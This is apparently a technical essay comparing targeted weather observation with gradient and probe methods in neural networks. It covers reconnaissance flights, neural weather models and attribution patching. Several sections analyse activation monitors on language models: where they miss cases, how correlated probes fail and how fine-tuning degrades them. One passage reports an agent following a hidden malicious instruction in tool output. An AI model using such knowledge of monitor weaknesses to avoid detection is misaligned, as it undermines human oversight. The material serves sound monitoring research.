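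Torn reports that drone flights in 2015 and 2016, which also used sensitivity maps, significantly reduced errors in forecasts of storm position, and attributes part of the reduction to the maps. But the experiments compared forecasts with and without the dropsondes, so they cannot show how much the maps contributed.

Neither the rainfall nor the hurricane calculation simulates how data assimilation will use the reading. In July 2026, NOAA still listed developing objective, ensemble-based sampling strategies as a goal for the river flights. In *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, Doyle and Lloveras (2026) propose using gradients from neural weather models as additional guidance.

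### Gains in recent seasons

The atmospheric river programme has grown quickly. Bartlett, Capute and colleagues count 68 flights and 1,558 dropsondes over a record 42 observing periods in the 2025–26 season. CW3E's *Global Atmospheric River Reconnaissance Underway for the 2025–2026 Water Year* (2026) announced an expansion to several ocean basins in the Northern Hemisphere, and partner aircraft flew from bases as far apart as Japan and Ireland. In April 2026, OPB's *‘Hurricane Hunter’ crew spent 6 weeks at PDX, studying atmospheric rivers* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether NOAA's jet would return to Portland, Oregon, the following winter.

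The US weather service now runs data-denial experiments in near real time. According to NOAA, the flights of 2022–23 improved forecasts by about 12% or more in some regions. For the 40 observing periods of 2023–24, rainfall forecasts for the western United States improved by 1.6% to 3.2%, depending on the amount of rain and the measure of accuracy. In 2025–26, the dropsondes reduced errors in the transport of water vapour at landfall by about 3.6% in one-day forecasts and 6.9% in five-day forecasts. These figures use different measures, so they do not show a trend. Single cases can show much larger improvements, such as a 17% reduction in rainfall error on 14 February 2026, but that figure applies to a selected region.

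CW3E tested the 2026 flights with a different forecast model. Zheng (2026), in *Evaluation of 2026 AR Recon Observations for the Analysis and Forecasting*, found that the dropsondes improved the starting state in 75% of observing periods, made little difference in 20% and made it worse in 5%. She attributes the failures to data assimilation, including flaws in the estimated error covariances and a scheme that treats all readings as simultaneous. A better starting state does not guarantee a better forecast, and her forecast results are still preliminary.

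These results are more encouraging than those from 2011, when Hamill and colleagues found no significant gain. The recent flights released about 37 dropsondes per observing period, compared with about eight per case in 2011. They also concentrated on moisture beneath cloud, which satellites observe poorly, and the weather service judged them largely by rain and water vapour in the region they were meant to help. The forecasting system differed too. Any of these differences could explain the larger gains, even if the targets were no better chosen.

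### The missing random comparison

Like the earlier campaigns, the recent flights released no dropsondes at random places for comparison. Their records therefore show the total benefit of extra measurements near an important storm, but not how much of it came from calculating where to measure.

Comparing targeted dropsondes with other observations is a poor substitute for comparing them with untargeted dropsondes. Ralph and colleagues cite a study of four cases from 2018 in which the dropsondes had twice as much impact per observation as the balloon network downstream. But the dropsondes fell over a thinly observed ocean, so they might have had a large impact even if they had been dropped there at random. The 1–3% gain from 2016 can't serve as a baseline for flights without a targeting calculation either, because 533 of the 724 dropsondes came from the US storm flights, and planners had used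 sensitivity maps for some of those flights.

The existing data would allow a better test without new flights. By Zheng's count, the river programme has released 9,050 dropsondes since 2016. A centre could divide them into those inside and outside the areas the calculation marked as sensitive, and remove equal numbers from each group, much as Qin and colleagues did for four tropical cyclones. The planners had considered all these places worth visiting, so the test would probably understate the advantage of sensitive areas over randomly chosen ones.

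Comparing the two groups by impact scores would take less computation, but the comparison would be partly circular. The gradient is a factor in every score, so readings in sensitive areas will tend to have large scores, whether beneficial or harmful, even if the targeting achieves nothing. A centre would have to check whether these readings are more beneficial on average, and then confirm the result by removing the data.

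## The formal comparison between weather models and neural networks

Backpropagation computes the gradient in a neural network, but targeted weather observation also relies on error estimates, instruments and data assimilation, some of which have no counterpart in neural networks.

### Matching the terms

Abarbanel, Rozdeba and Shirman (2017) worked out much of the correspondence in *Machine Learning, Deepest Learning*. They matched the layers of a network to the time steps of a forecast, so that adding layers is like using shorter steps. They also derived backpropagation from the same kind of minimisation problem that data assimilation solves.

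Their comparison is about training, where the program has inputs and desired outputs and searches for the weights. It treats the activations in between as unobserved, like the parts of the atmosphere without instruments. A monitor works on a trained network, so its operator can look up every weight and activation. The terms match as follows for a trained network.

| Weather forecasting | Monitoring a neural network |
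|---|---|
| Forecast time | Layer depth |
| Starting state | Activations at a chosen layer |
| Forecast model from then on | Remaining layers |
| Forecast metric J | An output score, such as the difference between two answers' scores |
| Existing observations | Existing monitors |
| Extra dropsonde | Extra probe |
| Instrument error | Variation in the activations unrelated to the monitored property |
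| Error in the analysis | No exact counterpart; the nearest is uncertainty about what the activations mean |
| Data assimilation | None; the monitor raises an alert or stays silent |

Layer depth corresponds imperfectly to time, because a weather model applies the same equations at every step, while each layer of a network has its own weights. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the exact Jacobian of every layer in three language models, using 1,000 samples of text. Early layers mostly rotated a small disturbance, while late layers mostly stretched or shrank it. A rule that works at one depth may therefore fail at another.

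They also multiplied the Jacobians together, which gives the network's equivalent of the tangent linear model. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, disturbances at the first layer reached the last one mainly along about seven directions. These correspond to the leading singular vectors of a weather model. Small changes in the other directions hardly affect the output, but a probe could still detect them.

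A language model also has token positions, which are a little like locations on a map, except that influence runs only from earlier tokens to later ones. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, wrote out the adjoint equations for a simplified model of this type. They measured a position's influence by its share of the total squared gradient. They separately measured how visible a disturbance at that position remains through a chosen set of readouts. In their simulations, making the positions more equally visible did not always reduce the imbalance in influence.

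### Exact readings with uncertain meaning

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a note on the advantages of studying artificial networks over brains, points out that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like. This makes sites much easier to compare than in meteorology. A meteorologist cannot send an aircraft to every possible target, but a researcher can record activations at all sites in one pass over a set of prompts, then train a probe on each.

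It also removes the basis of the weather formula. When the starting state is known exactly, the error covariance is zero, so the formula gives every reading a value of zero.

It remains uncertain what the activations mean, for instance whether a request is malicious, and what the model will do next. Gao (2026) shows in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that activations add no information to the complete input, because the network computes them from it. A probe can still be worthwhile, since a small classifier that reads the text may need far more data or computation to find the same property.

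The future behaviour of language models is uncertain partly because they usually generate text with some randomness. Gao tested an AI agent on a set of tasks in which a tool returned text containing a hidden malicious instruction, running each task up to ten times. In 31 of the 82 usable cases, the agent followed the instruction in some runs but not in others.

An exact reading does not guarantee a usable signal either. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) examined whether the middle layers of 26 models carry information about the quality of the model's next-token decisions beyond what its output confidence provides. In some models, none of the measured layers had a useful linear signal.

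Ensemble methods from weather forecasting suggest a replacement for the missing error covariance. Many prompts labelled as harmful or harmless replace the many forecasts from different starting states, and the label replaces J. The covariance between the label and a reading then determines how much the reading reduces uncertainty about the label. This is ordinary linear regression, which is one way to train a probe. It is the part of the theory that transfers best to reading a network, and it doesn't need an adjoint because it involves no backward pass.

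### An exact derivative and a system that can be rerun

Two differences help adjoint methods transfer from weather models to neural networks. Unlike many weather adjoints, backpropagation differentiates the same program that produces the output, so the derivative is exact apart from rounding. The language model is also itself the system of interest, whereas a weather model only approximates the atmosphere.

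A neural weather model imitates a real atmosphere, so an exact derivative of the model can still be a poor estimate of how the atmosphere responds to a small change. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to imitate Lorenz's three-variable system. Its forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance, yet its sensitivities could differ most from those of the true equations where it forecast best.

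For a language model, the main restriction is that the derivative covers only one pass through the network. The model then picks a token, a discrete choice with no useful derivative, and starts another pass. So J usually has to be a score computed before that choice, although the behaviour that matters may come hundreds of tokens later. Even an exact derivative is reliable only for small changes.

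This last problem is less serious than in weather forecasting because anyone with access to the network can check the estimate. Let a be the activation at a site, δ the proposed change, and J(a) the output score as a function of that activation. Activation patching measures

J(a + δ) − J(a)

and attribution patching estimates this as the gradient of J multiplied by δ. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the measured change as the reference for judging the estimate. A researcher can calculate gradients for all sites, pick a shortlist, and rerun the network only for those.

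Rerunning a network also lets a researcher test whether sites chosen using the gradient are better than randomly chosen ones, a comparison the flight campaigns lacked. Changing a hundred random sites takes only a hundred runs.

### An alert instead of a correction

In data assimilation, a weakly informative reading still has some value because it shifts the analysis a little. A monitor eventually has to raise an alert or not, so its value depends on where the operator sets the threshold. In one of Gao's tests, the monitor scored an unsafe attempt higher than a safe one about 92% of the time. But with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases containing an unsafe attempt.

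False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The weather formula has no term for false alarms, so a planner who used it unchanged could choose a site where the monitor ranks cases well but is useless when false alarms are kept to an acceptable number.

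A misleading monitor reading causes a false alarm or a missed case, but it doesn't change the network's activations, so it can't spoil the output the way a bad observation can spoil a forecast.

*From Gradients to Riccati Geometry* (2026) proposes a method closer to data assimilation. After each token, a Kalman filter would compare the model's predicted probabilities with the token that appeared, and adjust the activations before the next step. Ordinary monitors don't feed into such a correction, but if one did, the sensitivity of J would again help determine the value of a reading.

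### Networks that change under training

Planners calculate new targets for each flight because the weather changes every day, even though the laws of physics stay the same. Similarly, a network's weights are fixed between updates, but the gradient differs from prompt to prompt. An average over many prompts could guide where to place a monitor until the next update.

Further training can make that choice outdated. Fernando and Guitchounts examined one model, OLMo 3 7B, before, during and after its main training. The effective number of directions in which early disturbances reached the final layer fell from about 326 to about 42, so training largely determines what the output is sensitive to.

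Probes can also degrade when the model they monitor is updated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, froze the probes, and tested them after various updates to the models. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training, caused a large drop in performance in 43–54% of the tests. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits, did so in only 1–3%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast.

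This makes the weather method harder to apply to neural networks, but mostly by adding maintenance, since an operator can recompute the gradients after each update. In Duan's tests, most of the signal had moved to a different direction instead of disappearing, and realigning the activations restored the probes without new labels in all 111 cases that needed repair.

### A site to change and a site to read

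A site can be much more useful for one of the two purposes than for the other, as a small example shows. Suppose good and bad requests are equally common, and sites A and B each have a single activation. At A, the gradient of J is 5, and the average activation differs by 0.1 between good and bad requests. At B, the gradient is 0.1 and the difference is 3. At both sites, the activation is normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.

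Replacing a typical good activation with a typical bad one changes J by the gradient times the difference, if J is linear over that range. The change is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 at A and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 at B, so A is the better place for this intervention.

A probe with its threshold halfway between the two averages does far better at B. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) gives the error rate for this standard problem as

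Φ(−Δ/2)

where Δ, the separation, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of J | 5 | 0.1 |
| Difference between good and bad cases | 0.1 | 3 |
| Change in J from swapping good for bad | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Probe errors with a midpoint threshold | 48% | 7% |
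| Bad cases caught when 1% of good cases raise an alert | 1.3% | 75% |

A monitor at A would do barely better than chance. Ordinary variation there moves J by about 5, ten times as much as the difference between good and bad requests does, so most of the output's dependence on A is unrelated to whether the request is bad. The ensemble version of the weather formula, with the label in place of J, ranks the sites correctly for reading. Reading A removes about 0.25% of the variance in the label, and reading B removes 69%.

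Even a monitor at B could be frustrating to use. If only one request in a thousand is bad, about one alert in 14 is genuine at the 1% setting.

The gradient alone is not quite enough to rank interventions either, because the ranking also depends on the intended change. The gradient is 50 times larger at A, but the swap has only 1.7 times the effect there. Adding the same amount to both activations, as a steering vector might, would have 50 times the effect at A.

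The gradient also depends on units, much as singular vectors depend on the norm. Doubling an activation and halving the weights that use it would leave the network's output unchanged but halve the gradient at that site. Activation scales also differ between real networks. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that the average variance of an activation within a class was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000–7,000 in a Gemma model. Multiplying the gradient by the actual change in activation removes the dependence on units.

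Real sites contain thousands of activations, so researchers have to choose a direction as well as a place. Suppose good and bad cases differ by 1 in each of two activations, but the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in one and 0.5 in the other. The best probe gives the quieter activation 16 times as much weight. But to make a good case look like a typical bad one, a researcher has to change both activations by 1. In real models, Sadeghi and Becker found this kind of difference between the direction for detecting a bad case and the direction for producing one, even when side effects on unrelated text were held equal.

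### Why a second monitor may add little

Suppose an operator already has one probe with a separation of 1.5, which makes errors in about 23% of cases, and adds an equally good one. If the two probes' noise is independent, the best combination has a separation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.12 and an error rate of 14%. If their noise has a correlation of 0.9, the combined separation is only 1.54, and the error rate falls only to about 22%.

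For n equally good probes with separation d and the same noise correlation ρ between each pair, the combined separation is

d √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With ρ at 0.9, even an unlimited number of probes would reach only 1.58. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues found this pattern of diminishing gains in the visual cortex of mice (*Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, 2021). They recorded about 330 neurons at a time, and information about the direction of a moving image grew more slowly than the number of neurons. When they shuffled the data to remove the shared noise, the information grew linearly.

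Two probes on the same residual stream are likely to share much of their noise, because each layer adds to what was there before. Putting the second probe on a different model may not solve this problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared probes on pairs of models and found that their errors were usually positively correlated. Disagreement between the probes in a pair exposed only about 40% of the better one's mistakes.

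Shared noise can also be useful. Suppose the added reading has no separation, but its noise has a correlation of 0.9 with that of the original probe. Subtracting most of the added reading from the original cancels much of the noise, which raises the separation from 1.5 to 3.44 and cuts the error rate to about 4%. An operator who tested each probe separately and kept the best ones would discard the added reading. Similarly, in the weather example, a site with zero gradient was well worth observing.

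### Four expectations

The comparison leads to four expectations that experiments on language models can test.

1. Gradients should rank interventions. For small changes, the gradient multiplied by the change should put sites in nearly the same order as full reruns do. To be useful in practice, it should also choose better sites than random selection or a fixed layer, the counterpart of the fixed target in the ocean experiments.

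2. Gradients alone should not rank monitoring sites. Some correlation would be unsurprising, because training may strengthen signals that the output uses. But the sites with the largest gradients should often not be the ones with the best probes. If they consistently were, the distinction between reading and intervening would matter much less than the theory implies. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, report a related split between the best layers for reading and steering.

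3. Added monitors should bring diminishing gains, especially when they make the same mistakes. A second probe should therefore be judged by what it adds to the existing one, and its accuracy on its own could be misleading in either direction.

4. Large perturbations should break the gradient estimate in a way that researchers can detect. Zhang and Wang's reliability score divides the size of the leading term that the estimate omits, which comes from the curvature of J, by the size of the estimate itself. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The score is closely related to the twin test from meteorology. If J has only a linear and a quadratic part, and the score is below 1, relative nonlinearity is exactly twice the score, as in the earlier squaring example, where they are 0.25 and 0.125. Like the twin test, the score can miss an effect that levels off equally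 in both directions. If J is tanh(a), an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, a change of 3 from a = 0 gives an estimate of 3 and a true effect of just under 1, yet the score is zero. Rerunning the network with the full change would reveal the error immediately.

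## Experiments with neural weather models

Neural weather models learn to forecast from past weather, usually from ECMWF's ERA5 reconstruction, instead of solving the equations of air flow. A typical model takes the state of the global atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and uses that prediction as input for the next step. These models now rival conventional ones in accuracy and run much faster. A researcher can also find the gradient of J with respect to the starting state in minutes, without writing an adjoint.

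For targeting, this gradient has to describe the atmosphere as well as the network.

### Why accurate forecasts can have wrong gradients

Training adjusts a network to match the correct output, which constrains its derivatives only indirectly. Suppose the correct output for an input x is x itself, and the network computes x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The network is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11, while the true slope is always 1.

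Inputs that vary together cause a different problem. Suppose J is really twice the temperature at some point, and the pressure there, in suitable units, always equals the temperature in the training data. A network could calculate J from the temperature, from the pressure, or from their sum, and would forecast equally well each time. Its gradient with respect to temperature would be 2, 0 or 1, respectively. Either variable would predict J equally well, but in the real atmosphere only a change in temperature would affect J.

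### Comparisons with weather adjoints

In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) examined Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. They defined J as the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay in a 36-hour forecast. They compared the gradient from a neural model, SFNO, with one that an earlier study calculated using the US Navy's COAMPS adjoint, which includes moist processes.

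According to both gradients, extra moisture in the same narrow filament of an atmospheric river west of Portugal would strengthen the storm. The patterns for temperature and wind were also very similar, although SFNO's were coarser and had lower peaks. The comparison was only by eye, because the two models used different starting data, variables and grids.

Baño-Medina and colleagues also changed SFNO's starting state in proportion to the gradient, by amounts similar to typical analysis errors. This raised the kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s² in parts of the bay, and the opposite change lowered it by as much. The nearly symmetrical response suggests that the linear approximation held fairly well over 36 hours. When they moved the changes 20 degrees west, or 20 degrees west and 25 degrees north, to areas of low sensitivity, the forecast hardly changed. They don't show the data for this last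 test, which is the kind of placement control that the flight campaigns lacked.

SFNO also showed signs of unphysical behaviour. Its gradient showed a sensitivity high in the atmosphere for which Baño-Medina and colleagues knew no physical reason. The gradient depended heavily on geopotential, which describes the height of pressure surfaces. Geopotential varies closely with temperature and pressure, so this could be an example of the problem with related inputs. The changes to the starting state altered surface pressure less than similar changes had in the physical model.

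Backpropagation through SFNO, like an adjoint, calculates a first-order response around one particular forecast. The paper's description of SFNO's gradients as free of the linear assumptions behind an adjoint is therefore misleading.

Doyle and Lloveras extend the evidence beyond one storm, reporting correlations of 0.7 or more between neural and conventional sensitivities in over 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. At a correlation of 0.7, one sensitivity map accounts for about half the variance in the other. That may be enough to find the right region, but it leaves considerable doubt about where in the region to release a few dropsondes.

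In *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) tested the neural model GraphCast at a single point and got less favourable results. They first confirmed that its tangent linear and adjoint calculations agreed to 15 digits, so a programming error could not explain the results. They then defined J as the temperature at one point in a jet stream and calculated its sensitivity to conditions six hours earlier.

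In MPAS-A, the physical model used for comparison, J was sensitive to temperatures upstream, as expected. In GraphCast, J was sensitive to temperature only at the original point, as though the air had stayed still for six hours. GraphCast's sensitivity to wind was more realistic but noisy. Its sensitivity to moisture was about ten times as large as MPAS-A's, but some of this difference may arise because the MPAS-A adjoint left out processes such as convection.

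Tian and colleagues also tested NeuralGCM, which combines conventional equations for air flow with neural networks for processes such as cloud formation. It showed the expected upstream sensitivity, probably in part because of the air-flow equations, but with noise at some heights.

These results do not necessarily contradict those for Xynthia. The networks were different, and averaging J over a large area can cancel noise that is obvious when J is the temperature at one point.

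### A fluid with a known adjoint

A neural model's gradient may differ from a physical model's because the two models use different grids or variables, even if the neural model's gradient is right. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* avoids this ambiguity by using a simulated fluid between a hot plate below and a cold plate above. The researchers trained four types of network on 50 runs of the simulation and tested them on 20 others. They could then compare each network's gradient with the adjoint of the simulation that produced its training data.

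All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% after 100 steps. J was the average temperature in a small region 20 steps ahead. In the table, the gradient error is the size of the difference from the true gradient, divided by the size of the true gradient. Pattern similarity is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated patterns.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Gradient error | Pattern similarity |
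|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | 0.3 |

Three of the four networks had a gradient error above 1, which is the error of a map with zero sensitivity everywhere. This was partly because their gradients were too large, which would not affect a ranking of places. But even with ideal rescaling, a pattern with a similarity of 0.3 would have an error of about 0.95, only slightly better than the all-zero map.

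The best forecaster also had the best gradient, so accuracy and correct sensitivities may be related. The relationship is unreliable, though, because Swin Transformer forecast almost as well as the best network over the 20 steps that mattered for J, but its gradient was not comparably good. Four networks are too few to say how often this happens. The study suggests that the networks' designs explain the differences, but it did not test this separately.

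The researchers also made larger changes to the starting state, and each network's gradient predicted that network's own response well, even when the real fluid would have responded quite differently. The gradients therefore accurately described networks that had learned the wrong dependencies.

The study's second experiment used a network that forecasts El Niño up to 20 months ahead. No matching adjoint exists to check its gradients against, so the researchers averaged them over 11 El Niño events and checked them in other ways. The patterns did not depend on any single strong event, they predicted the network's response to larger changes, and they resembled known precursors such as weakening trade winds. In the convection networks, wrong gradients had also predicted the networks' responses, so only the resemblance to known precursors is evidence that the El Niño gradients are physically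 right. This evidence is fairly weak because it cannot validate a sensitivity that nobody already expected.

### Where errors grow slowly

Higgs and colleagues trained a network on Lorenz's three-variable system. Its sensitivities could be least accurate where its forecasts were best. The system's path circles within one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Inside a lobe, small disturbances change the forecast little, so a network can forecast well with the wrong derivatives. Near the crossing, disturbances grow quickly and forecasting is harder, but the network's derivatives were closer to the true ones.

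This result is somewhat encouraging for targeting, which is meant to find fast-growing errors. However, it may partly reflect how Higgs and colleagues measured agreement. They compared the overall pattern of the derivatives, and when one direction of growth dominates, a network can score well by getting only that direction right.

They also compared the gradient with other methods for explaining a network's output. These methods can give different answers even when each is working correctly. For J = x² at x = 3, the gradient is 6. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common method, gives 18. Integrated gradients averages the gradient between a chosen baseline and the input, then multiplies that average by the input minus the baseline. With a baseline of zero, it gives 9, which equals the change in J between x = 0 and x = 3.

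Higgs and colleagues used Lorenz's equations to calculate a physical reference for each kind of explanation method. With one exception, the sizes of the scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, compared with only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference for a different kind of method. A poor match between an explanation and an adjoint may therefore mean only that the two measure different things.

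### Repeating the gradient step

A researcher can also follow the gradient for a short distance, recalculate it, and repeat. Vonich and Hakim (2024) did this with GraphCast for the heatwave that struck the Pacific Northwest in June 2021. They defined J as the forecast error and adjusted the starting state to reduce it. This cut the ten-day forecast error over the region by more than 90%. The corrected starting state similarly improved the forecast of another neural model, Pangu-Weather, which suggests that the corrections removed real errors from the analysis.

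Vonich and Hakim then applied the method to 732 forecasts, two for every day of 2020. The search began with errors in the first two days of each forecast and extended the period by three days at a time, because the gradient becomes harder to follow in longer forecasts. With the settings they describe, correcting a 14-day forecast takes about 400 gradient steps, compared with three in ECMWF's calculation of key analysis errors.

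The squared error at ten days fell in every forecast, by 77% to 91%. The average reduction was 86%, which means the typical error fell by about 63%. In 61 forecasts corrected over 32 days, some skill remained until day 33, well beyond the usual two-week limit. The method also worked in twelve cases with a different reconstruction of past weather, so the gains did not depend on ERA5 alone.

These results show that a suitable starting state exists, but forecasters could not have found it in time, because the search uses the weather that followed. It is also unclear whether the new starting states were closer to the truth. In Pangu-Weather, the average improvement peaked at only 21%, on the fourth day, so the close agreement for the heatwave was not typical. Averaged over the year, the corrections strengthened the tropical circulation. Random errors in the analysis would mostly cancel over a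 year, so the pattern suggests a consistent bias in either ERA5 or GraphCast.

### Correcting the start or compensating for the model

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim tried correcting GraphCast's weights while leaving its starting state unchanged. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small, restricted change to a network's weights, and fitted a separate change for each of 36 starting dates in 2017. Adding about 90,000 adjustable numbers reduced the ten-day error by 86%, similar to the result from correcting the starting state. Adding only 1,536, about 0.004% of the model's size, reduced it by 71%.

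Changing the starting state and the model together gave little extra benefit. One experiment varied how strongly the search favoured one type of correction over the other, and the typical error fell by 74–80% whatever the balance. It was therefore impossible to tell from the improved forecast whether the fault had been in the starting state or in the model. ECMWF had met the same ambiguity when different norms produced different corrections but equally good forecasts.

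Vonich and Hakim next used Pangu-Weather as a check, keeping a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. When a change helped GraphCast alone, they rejected it and adjusted GraphCast's weights instead. The table gives the average reduction in 500-hectopascal height error over ten days.

| Correction | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
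| Starting state, without the check | 79% | 14% |
| Starting state, with the check | 31% | 21% |
| Starting state and GraphCast's weights, with the check | 75% | – |

Most of the improvement in GraphCast disappeared when the starting state also had to improve Pangu-Weather's forecasts, and most of it returned when GraphCast also used the changed weights. This is good evidence that the original corrections had largely compensated for faults in GraphCast. The rise from 14% to 21% in Pangu-Weather is weaker evidence of a better starting state, because the check used the same measure of error to select changes. A third model or independent observations would provide a fairer test.

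Without the matching starting state, the new weights reduced GraphCast's error by 7% on the first day but increased it by 9% on the fifth, so they were not a general improvement either. The corrections to the weights and the starting state had adapted to each other, and Vonich and Hakim are now unsure whether their 30-day forecasts show a real limit of predictability or partly result from overfitting.

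### Choosing where to observe

Researchers have begun to apply these gradients to targeting. CW3E (2025) proposed them as guidance for its atmospheric river flights because they take little computing. Doyle and Lloveras used GraphCast to study Storm Pedro, which caused flooding in France in February 2026. J was the error of a five-day forecast over western Europe and the eastern Atlantic. The sensitive areas tilted upstream with height, as they do in conventional adjoints. When Doyle and Lloveras repeated the gradient step, corrections in the western part of the area grew fastest and altered the jet stream that steered weather towards Europe.

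There were more than 20 research flights in the week around the start of that forecast, but Doyle and Lloveras did not test whether dropsondes in the sensitive areas improved the forecast more than dropsondes elsewhere. Their J also can't be computed until the outcome of the forecast is known, so to plan a flight they would need a different J, such as the forecast rainfall they had used for an earlier storm.

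They consider GraphCast's gradients valid for ten days or more. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) likewise calculated sensitivities for Hurricane Ian up to twelve days ahead. At that range the sensitive areas had spread to the Pacific, Asia and Europe, far more than a few aircraft could sample. Conventional adjoints cannot be used to check the gradients at such ranges. The gradients may look reasonable partly because the networks suppress some of the growth of small errors. Baño-Medina and colleagues cite work in which neural models failed to reproduce the rapid growth of tiny disturbances seen in physical models. If the networks do suppress this growth, their gradients would be smoother and easier to use but would represent the atmosphere less accurately.

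Calculating the CNOP, the most damaging starting error of a given size, relies less on any single gradient. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) calculated it in the neural model FuXi for three tropical cyclones. The study divided each error into the parts in the storm's core, its surroundings and the rest of the map, then tested how much each part changed the storm's track. The core had the largest effect for Chanhom, but the most sensitive region differed between storms. Always sending aircraft to the same distance from the centre would therefore miss some important errors.

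The whole perturbation changed the tracks much more than any one part did. The researchers attribute this to interactions between the regions, but a linear model could produce the same result by adding the separate effects. Testing for interactions would require comparing the effect of the whole perturbation with the sum of the separate effects. The researchers left targeted observations to a later study.

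Researchers can also use neural models to evaluate observations after they have been used. NOAA calculates observation impact in its neural model OCELOT with the two-gradient method, using backpropagation in place of a separate adjoint. Higgs and colleagues report that the method gave sensible rankings of observation types in another neural model, GraphDOP. But if the network has learned the wrong dependencies, an observation's score will reflect its value to that network, which may differ from its value to another forecasting system.

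### Gradients at the input and inside the network

All these studies calculated gradients with respect to physical quantities such as temperature and wind. The convection study also calculated them partway through the forecast, but still with respect to maps of temperature and velocity. None compared gradients at a network's hidden activations with an independent reference. A physical adjoint could not provide that reference, because a hidden activation has no fixed counterpart in the atmosphere.

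The internal gradients are still correct derivatives of the network's output, even if that output is inaccurate. Accurate output does not guarantee that the gradients describe anything outside the network, so anyone using a neural model to direct aircraft needs separate evidence that they do.

A language model is itself the object of study, so its gradients do not have to match those of a physical system. The results from the convection networks are encouraging here, because the gradients predicted the networks' responses well even when the physics was wrong. But those tests used fairly small changes to the input. Replacing an internal activation with one from another prompt can be a much larger change, and the gradient may predict its effect less well.

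## Patching experiments: whether gradients predict the effect of changing an activation

Researchers can change any activation in a language model, rerun the rest of the network, and check whether the gradient predicted the result. The gradient has usually identified components that matter, but it has predicted the size of each component's effect much less reliably.

### The measurement and the estimate

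A patching experiment starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. A common first prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The second prompt swaps the names. J can be the difference between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John".

Let a be the activation of one component on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the contrasting prompt, and δ = a′ − a. The component might be a neuron (a single unit in a feed-forward block) or an attention head (one of several parallel parts of an attention block). Activation patching measures the true change, J(a + δ) − J(a), and attribution patching estimates it as ∇J(a) · δ. Each measurement needs its own run, whereas one ordinary run on each prompt and one backward pass give the estimates for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7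 billion neuron sites in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and measuring them all would take one run for each.

In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) patched the connections between components of a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The gradient estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so they concluded that the estimates were too large by a factor of about two.

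The slope of 0.531 is weak evidence that gradients overestimate the effects, because a low correlation flattens a fitted line even when the estimates are the right size on average. An R-squared of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so in an ordinary least-squares fit this slope implies that the estimates and the measured effects were spread almost equally widely. The evidence of overestimation is better for the largest outliers. When Syed and colleagues moved one of these activations gradually towards its new value, J changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

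Ranking connections by these poor estimates nevertheless outperformed the leading automated method, which relies on actual patching, on two of three tasks. The test was how well each method recovered the groups of components that earlier researchers had linked to the behaviour.

Syed and colleagues also had to avoid a popular choice of J that measures how far the output has moved from the original. This measure is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so its gradient at that point is zero for every component.

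### A flat starting point

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed some important components of attention heads. A head gives each earlier token a weight, which depends on how well a "query" from the current token matches a "key" from the earlier one. If only one key changes, the weight is a sigmoid function of the match x:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This curve is almost flat when the weight is near 0 or 1. Suppose J is the weight itself and a patch adds 8 to a match of −6. The weight rises from 0.002 to 0.881, so the true change is 0.878. The slope at −6 is 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a change of 0.020. A researcher who ranked components by these estimates would put this one far too low.

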